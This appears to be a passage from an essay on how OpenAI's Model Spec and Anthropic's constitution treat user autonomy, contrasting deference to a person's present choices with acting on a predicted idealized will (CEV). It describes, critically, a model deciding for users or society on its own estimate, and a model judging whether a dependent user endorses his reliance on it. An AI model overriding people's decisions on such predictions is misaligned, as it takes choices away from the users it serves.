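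The Spec's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can mention the possible regret and help the user think, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. Mowshowitz summarizes the position as warning people when they are being idiots but letting them go ahead.

OpenAI extends this restraint to society as a whole, criticizing in the same passage a model that decides what future society should choose. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one that models should pursue autonomously. Models should instead follow a chain of command consisting of the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. This is almost the reverse of CEV, in which the AI acts on its own estimate of what humanity would want. OpenAI (2025) stated in an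 earlier version that it would not allow anyone to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that the new version keeps these red lines.

An assistant that followed either document would tell Ruth its prediction and then send the money to her brother. This gives idealized preferences less power than the two-approval rule, under which the idealized Ruth could have stopped the payment. Both companies set limits that a user cannot lift, but those limits do not depend on what the user would want after reflection. For ordinary decisions, a prediction about idealized preferences justifies a warning or a question, but the decision stays with the person as they are now.

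These documents describe the companies' aims. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Even a model that complied fully would have to judge for itself what a user would endorse on reflection. Suppose a lonely man talks to Claude every night. When Claude estimates whether he would endorse this, it is also judging its own conduct, and he may endorse it because a year of those conversations has left him with nobody else to talk to. Asking him before he starts how much he would want to rely on an AI, and recording his answer, would be more informative.
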